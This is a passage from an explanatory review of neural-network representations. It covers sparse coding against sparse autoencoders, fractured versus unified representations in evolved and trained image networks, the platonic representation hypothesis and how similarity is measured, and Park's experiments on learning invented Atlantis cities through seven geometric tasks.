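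The weights (1, 0) would be right for the red square but would give a red large object a score of only 0.4. To score red correctly in both pairs, the weights would have to give both square and large a score of zero. In two dimensions, only weights of zero can do that, and they would give red a score of zero too. An SAE's encoder has the same problem, because it also computes a weighted sum for each latent before applying the ReLU. Weights that work for the combinations in the training data can be wrong for others.

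Sparse coding avoids fixed encoder weights. Given a dictionary W, it searches afresh for each activation x for the values h that minimise

½‖x − Wh‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|.

An algorithm called FISTA starts with every value at zero, compares the reconstruction with x, adjusts all the values together, sets small ones to zero, and repeats. We can run a simplified version, without the penalty or FISTA's speedup, on the red large object at (0.4, −0.8). The first pass gives 0.4 for both red and large, as the SAE did. The next two passes raise both values to 0.64 and then 0.78, and later passes bring them closer to the correct answer of 1. For a red square, the first pass gives the correct answer of 1 for both red and square.

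This works because the three directions divide the plane into three sectors, one for each pair. If values can't be negative, the sector an activation falls in determines which pair is present. This is true whichever pairs appeared together in the training data, as long as the dictionary is right.

### Finding the right dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the methods on artificial activations with 50 to 10,000 variables, usually with ten active at once. The test data contained combinations missing from the training data. With the true dictionary, FISTA led to about 97% accuracy on these combinations at every size.

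It did much worse when it had to learn the dictionary from data. With up to 500 variables, it could still beat a linear probe on unseen combinations (92% to 83% in one comparison), but it fell behind with many more. At 10,000 variables, the values it recovered had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the true ones. SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

Replacing an SAE's encoder with FISTA while keeping the SAE's learned dictionary made little difference. The correlation with the true values was roughly 0.15 to 0.4 either way, but 0.75 to 0.95 when FISTA learned its own dictionary on smaller problems. The main fault was therefore in the directions of the SAE's dictionary, which recomputing the code for each input could not correct. TopK autoencoders did find nearly the right directions on small problems, but they too failed with 5,000 variables. More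 training data greatly improved the dictionaries that FISTA learned for 100 variables but barely helped most SAEs.

In these experiments the researchers calculated the activations directly from the variables, without training a model, so every error came from the method used to read them. A real model's own nonlinear layers might avoid such errors.

The evidence from real models is much more limited. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the methods on eight text classification datasets, using activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B:

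| Average accuracy | FISTA with its own dictionary | SAE latents | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

FISTA did better than the SAE on all eight datasets with Gemma, but its average advantage over raw activations was less than 0.2 percentage points in both models. The test texts were of the same kind as the training texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts in ordinary language, so their evidence about unseen combinations comes entirely from synthetic data. Those data suit sparse coding unusually well because each activation is an exact weighted sum of a few variables. Nobody knows how closely a language model's activations fit that description.

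## Shared and fractured knowledge when the world changes

A network trained before a new bridge opens will plan bad routes until someone trains it further. If it uses one internal map to plan routes, estimate distances and give directions, learning about the bridge from new routes could also correct its distance estimates and directions. If it stores the surrounding streets separately for each task, it may have to learn about the bridge three times. Two networks that are equally accurate before the bridge opens could therefore differ in accuracy after the same amount of retraining.

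### Fractured and entangled representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) hypothesises that ordinary training tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. A fractured representation stores one regularity in several disconnected places, for example by using one procedure for counting bricks and another for counting apples. An entangled representation lets things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing a person's hair colour in a generated image also changes the leaves in the background. The ideal is a unified factored representation, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent ones separate.

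A small example shows why fracture can be invisible until something changes. Suppose the correct output for an input x is its absolute value, |x|. One network computes w|x|, with a single weight w = 1. Another computes

a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x),

with a = b = 1, so that a handles positive inputs and b handles negative ones. The two networks give the same output for every input. Now the world changes and the correct output becomes 2|x|, but the new training examples are all positive. The first network learns w = 2 and is right everywhere. The second learns a = 2, but b stays at 1 because it has no effect on positive inputs. At x = −3 the first network gives 6 and the second still gives 3.

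Kumar and colleagues expect fractured knowledge to do the most harm where training data are sparse, because a rule learned in familiar cases may not carry over to rare ones. They also expect it to slow later learning. If a network does arithmetic one way for calculus and another for physics, learning a better method in calculus won't improve its physics.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

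The main evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Researchers can see what each neuron contributes by plotting its activation at every pixel as a picture.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then altered and combined the networks that generated them to make the next generation. NEAT starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. The site set no target, so users could choose whatever looked interesting, and one series of choices eventually produced a picture of a skull.

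Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as a series of ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps, the trained network's picture was effectively identical to the original.

The neurons differed between the two networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and later layers built the eyes, nose and mouth on top of it. In the trained network, most neurons showed an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appeared only in the output.

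The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, and most changes preserved the symmetry. In the trained network, the changes distorted the skull and usually broke its symmetry. The researchers found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem without altering the rest of the fruit. They published pictures for selected weights, which they describe as representative, and released the full set for all three images.

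The trained network might be orderly in a different set of coordinates, since a meaningful direction need not line up with a single neuron. Kumar and colleagues checked this in two ways. When they re-plotted the activations along their principal components, the trained network looked only slightly more organised. When they varied weights along random directions, the evolved skull again changed in meaningful ways, while the trained one became distorted. Networks built only from ReLUs also looked fractured, so the fracture does not require the original networks' mix of unusual activation functions, such as sines and bell curves.

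These experiments show that two networks with the same architecture and practically the same output can respond very differently to changes in their weights, as Braun and colleagues had already found for linear networks. But the training data covered every pixel, so the networks never had to handle an unfamiliar input. The researchers also changed the weights by hand. The evolved network's orderly response to these changes suggests that it would be easier to retrain, but the experiments didn't test how quickly or accurately it would learn a new picture.

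The cause of the difference is also unclear. Unlike the trained network, the evolved network grew gradually, had no fixed target and descended from networks that human users chose. It also used fewer connections. Kumar and colleagues emphasise the order of learning, because symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything resembling a skull. They cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley that used NEAT to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that the lack of a target mattered more than the algorithm.

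### Signs of fracture in larger models

Kumar and colleagues suggest that large language models have the same fault, but their evidence is much weaker. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but failed to replace chosen words in a sentence. It could also draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's.

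Each comparison used only three attempts per version, and the versions differ in difficulty. Replacing a word in a sentence can make the next word ungrammatical, which doesn't happen when replacing a number in a list. Kumar and colleagues interpret this interference from grammar as entanglement, but it could equally come from a single replacement procedure competing with a strong tendency to produce grammatical text.

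Better answers wouldn't refute the hypothesis either. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-4 might have learned one general procedure for addition, or just more special cases. Researchers can't tell which from outputs alone if the special cases cover everything they test.

Studies of network internals give more direct evidence. Othello-GPT's local rules are a clear example of fracture, and Kumar and colleagues cite similar findings on arithmetic in language models. But fracture did Othello-GPT little harm while the rules of the game stayed the same.

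*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that training to minimise average error systematically produces fractured, entangled representations, but leaves experiments to future work. Kumar and colleagues are less certain, suggesting that a network trained to draw many skulls might eventually use a single representation of symmetry for all of them, or might accumulate more fragmented ones.

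### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers a more optimistic view. It proposes that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal reality behind appearances. A photograph and a caption are two views of the same world, so a network trained on images and one trained on text should come to represent that world similarly. As support, the paper reports that the distances between items in vision and language models' representations become more similar as the models get larger.

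One explanation they offer is that as the number of tasks grows, fewer representations are good enough for all of them. This resembles Grimm and colleagues' result on planning.

The two hypotheses are in tension but don't strictly contradict each other. A similarity score measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs, not how they compute the arrangement. Two networks could place the left and right halves of a face in similar positions and still compute each half separately.

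Critics have also questioned what the models are supposed to converge on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues' theory assumes a one-to-one correspondence between events in the world and what each sensor records. Under this assumption, events would occur together at the same rates in images and text. Real captions leave out most of what is in a photograph, so the assumption can hold only approximately. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the reported similarity may come from spurious correlations, and recommends studying what representations do in tasks. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence that models learning the same environment converge, but finds that architecture limits this convergence.

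### How similar two representations are

Much of the debate concerns measurement. A common score is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of X be the first network's representation of one input, and each row of Y the second network's representation of the same input. The tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then record how similar each network makes every pair of inputs. After centring both tables,

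CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and ‖K‖ and ‖L‖ are the tables' overall sizes. The score is 1 if the tables have the same pattern. Rotating either representation leaves it unchanged.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the width and depth of large models both inflate this score. Width matters because the CKA of even unrelated representations tends to rise with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. Earlier researchers, including Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), had proposed corrections for this bias, but only for CKA. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, and deeper models have more pairs of layers that could score highly by chance.

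To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues randomly shuffle which text goes with which image and recalculate the highest score, repeating this many times. They set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score s to

max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

If the real score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, for example, the corrected score is only about 0.17.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, compared using 1,024 images with matching text, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before the correction and 0.45 after it. The corrected scores no longer rose systematically with model size.

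A different measure was much less affected by the correction, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. For each item, it takes the ten nearest neighbours in each representation and calculates the share they have in common. Two unrelated representations of 1,024 items would share only about 1% of neighbours by chance, however wide the networks are. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

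In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply that this comparison mixes up two differences between the measures. CKA covers all pairs of items and depends on numerical similarities, while the neighbour measure covers only close items and ignores exact distances. They added a measure that covers the whole dataset but also ignores exact distances. For each representation, they built a minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and then counted the links that the two trees shared. This overlap also generally rose with model capacity after correction.

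The trend weakened when You and colleagues required the lengths of shared links to match. They gave each shared link the weight

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / t),

where D₁ and D₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two representations, and t sets how much disagreement to tolerate. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at t = 1 but less than 0.0001 at t = 0.01. Even a moderate setting therefore demands a very close match, and it is not surprising that independently trained networks fail to meet it.

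The evidence for convergence across a whole dataset also overlaps with the evidence about neighbours, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half the tree. Both studies still support a limited form of the platonic hypothesis, in which more capable models increasingly agree on which items are related. Neither tests whether this agreement makes a model more accurate or easier to update.

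### Seven tasks about the same cities

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested both convergence and updating in a world small enough to control. The world consists of 5,075 real cities, placed on a flat map by longitude and latitude. Each city has a random number as its name, and the network never receives its coordinates. It learns only from questions and answers of seven kinds:

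- the distance between two cities
- the area of the triangle formed by three cities
- the angle formed by three cities
- the compass direction from one city to another
- the perimeter of a shape with cities at its corners
- whether a city lies inside the region enclosed by others
- whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two others.

Park trained small six-layer transformers on different selections of these tasks, with a million examples per task. The models could learn six of the tasks when trained on one task at a time, and in all six cases a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from the activations. But the representations had very different shapes: training on distances arranged the cities in threads, training on angles produced a two-dimensional surface, and training on compass directions produced separate clusters.

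The networks achieved similarly high accuracy on their own tasks, although their scores cannot be compared directly because some measure error in degrees or distance and others measure the percentage of correct answers. As with the skull, the networks could perform similarly well without similar representations. The arrangement was nearly fixed after about 15% of training, while accuracy continued to improve.

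Training networks on two tasks instead of one made their representations much more alike. CKA between single-task networks was as low as 0.48, but it exceeded 0.84 for every pair of two-task networks. CKA rose even between networks with no task in common, and their average levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers with two or three tasks.

The problems that Gröger and colleagues identified can't easily explain this increase, because Park's networks all had the same width and the comparisons used matching layers and several thousand cities. But the two-task networks also trained on twice as many distinct examples in the same total number of training steps. Park attributes the convergence to the variety of tasks. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of more varied tasks from the effect of more varied examples. It also used only one architecture,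 so it tests just one of the proposed causes of platonic convergence.

Sharing a representation may also have made one task possible to learn. The network failed to learn the line-crossing task when trained on it alone, but succeeded when Park added any one of the other six tasks. Park suggests that the network learned a map of the cities from the added task and could use it for the crossing task. Adding a second task did improve accuracy, though other effects of mixed training could also have helped.

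### Adding Atlantis

Park then trained one network on all seven tasks. It learned them all, and its largest principal components showed a recognisable map of the world without any probe. If the network used this map for every task, it should have been able to learn a new city's position from one task and use it in the other six.

To test this, Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis. Adding them did not change any answers about existing cities. Park then trained copies of the network on 100,000 further examples of one task, each involving at least one Atlantis city, along with some of the original training data to prevent forgetting.

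The results depended strongly on the training task. After training on angles, the network improved on all seven kinds of questions about Atlantis. After training on distances, it could answer questions about distances to Atlantis but did not improve on the other tasks.

The distance examples contained enough information to locate the Atlantis cities. Distances to three known cities that aren't in a straight line fix a point on a flat map, and each Atlantis city appeared in about a thousand examples or more. The network evidently learned to answer the distance questions without giving these cities positions that the other tasks could use.

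Park calls distance a "divergent" task because its representation was unusually different from the others when a separate network was trained on each task. The more similar two tasks' representations were in these single-task networks, the more training on one task tended to help with Atlantis questions in the other. The relationship was noisy, but any relationship is surprising because the similarity scores came from networks that had never learned both tasks.

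Adding a second task did not solve the problem. Park fine-tuned the network on each of the 21 possible pairs of tasks and expected each pair to improve every score as much as the better of its two tasks did alone. For example, if training on angles alone raised the score for compass directions by 0.8 and training on distances alone raised it by 0.1, training on both should raise it by 0.8. Pairs that included distance consistently did worse than this. The distance examples were correct and consistent with the others, yet including them made the network worse at using what it had learned about Atlantis.

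The representations differed in the same way. Park fitted a linear probe to the positions of existing cities and applied it to the new cities in Atlantis. The errors in the recovered coordinates were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning included distances as when it did not. The new cities lay off the surface that held the existing ones.

Park trained a network with Atlantis in its data from the beginning to test whether Atlantis's location in the middle of an ocean made it hard to represent. The probe located the invented cities as accurately as any others, so neither their position nor the architecture prevented the network from representing them. A network twice as wide also had trouble with pairs that included distance, so limited capacity is an unlikely explanation too.

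This control shows that the failure arose during fine-tuning, but it doesn't identify the exact cause. The network trained on Atlantis from the start learned about it through all seven tasks, while the fine-tuned networks had new examples from only one or two. Park also warns that the link between a task's separate representation and its effect on fine-tuning is correlational, and doesn't claim that making the representations more similar would improve the results. Only the distance task clearly diverged, so something else about learning from distances could be responsible.

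### Readable and updatable representations

A representation is readable if a simple function can recover the state of the world from it while the network's weights stay fixed. It is updatable if training the network on a new fact in one context also corrects its predictions in other contexts that depend on that fact. Park's seven-task network had a highly readable map of the existing cities, but whether it could add new cities correctly depended on which task supplied the training examples.

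How well a model can be updated therefore depends on more than its representation. Every fine-tuned copy started with the same weights and the same map, but fine-tuning on angles placed Atlantis on that map and fine-tuning on distances did not. Fine-tuning can also destroy information, as in the orbit experiments, so a network's failure after an update doesn't prove that its original representation was poor.

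Park's results are compatible with two explanations. The network may have been fractured all along, with the distance task relying partly on its own hidden record of the cities. Or all seven tasks may have used the shared map, but gradient descent fit the new distances in an easier way than by adding cities to that map. Park leans towards the second explanation, in which a network can be modular when it computes an answer but not when training changes its weights.

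An experiment like the Othello edits could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could move an Atlantis city's activations to the correct place on the map, without changing any weights, and ask the model all seven kinds of question. If every answer were right, the tasks would share a usable map and the fault would lie in how fine-tuning changes it. If only the distance answers were wrong, that task would probably depend on information stored elsewhere.
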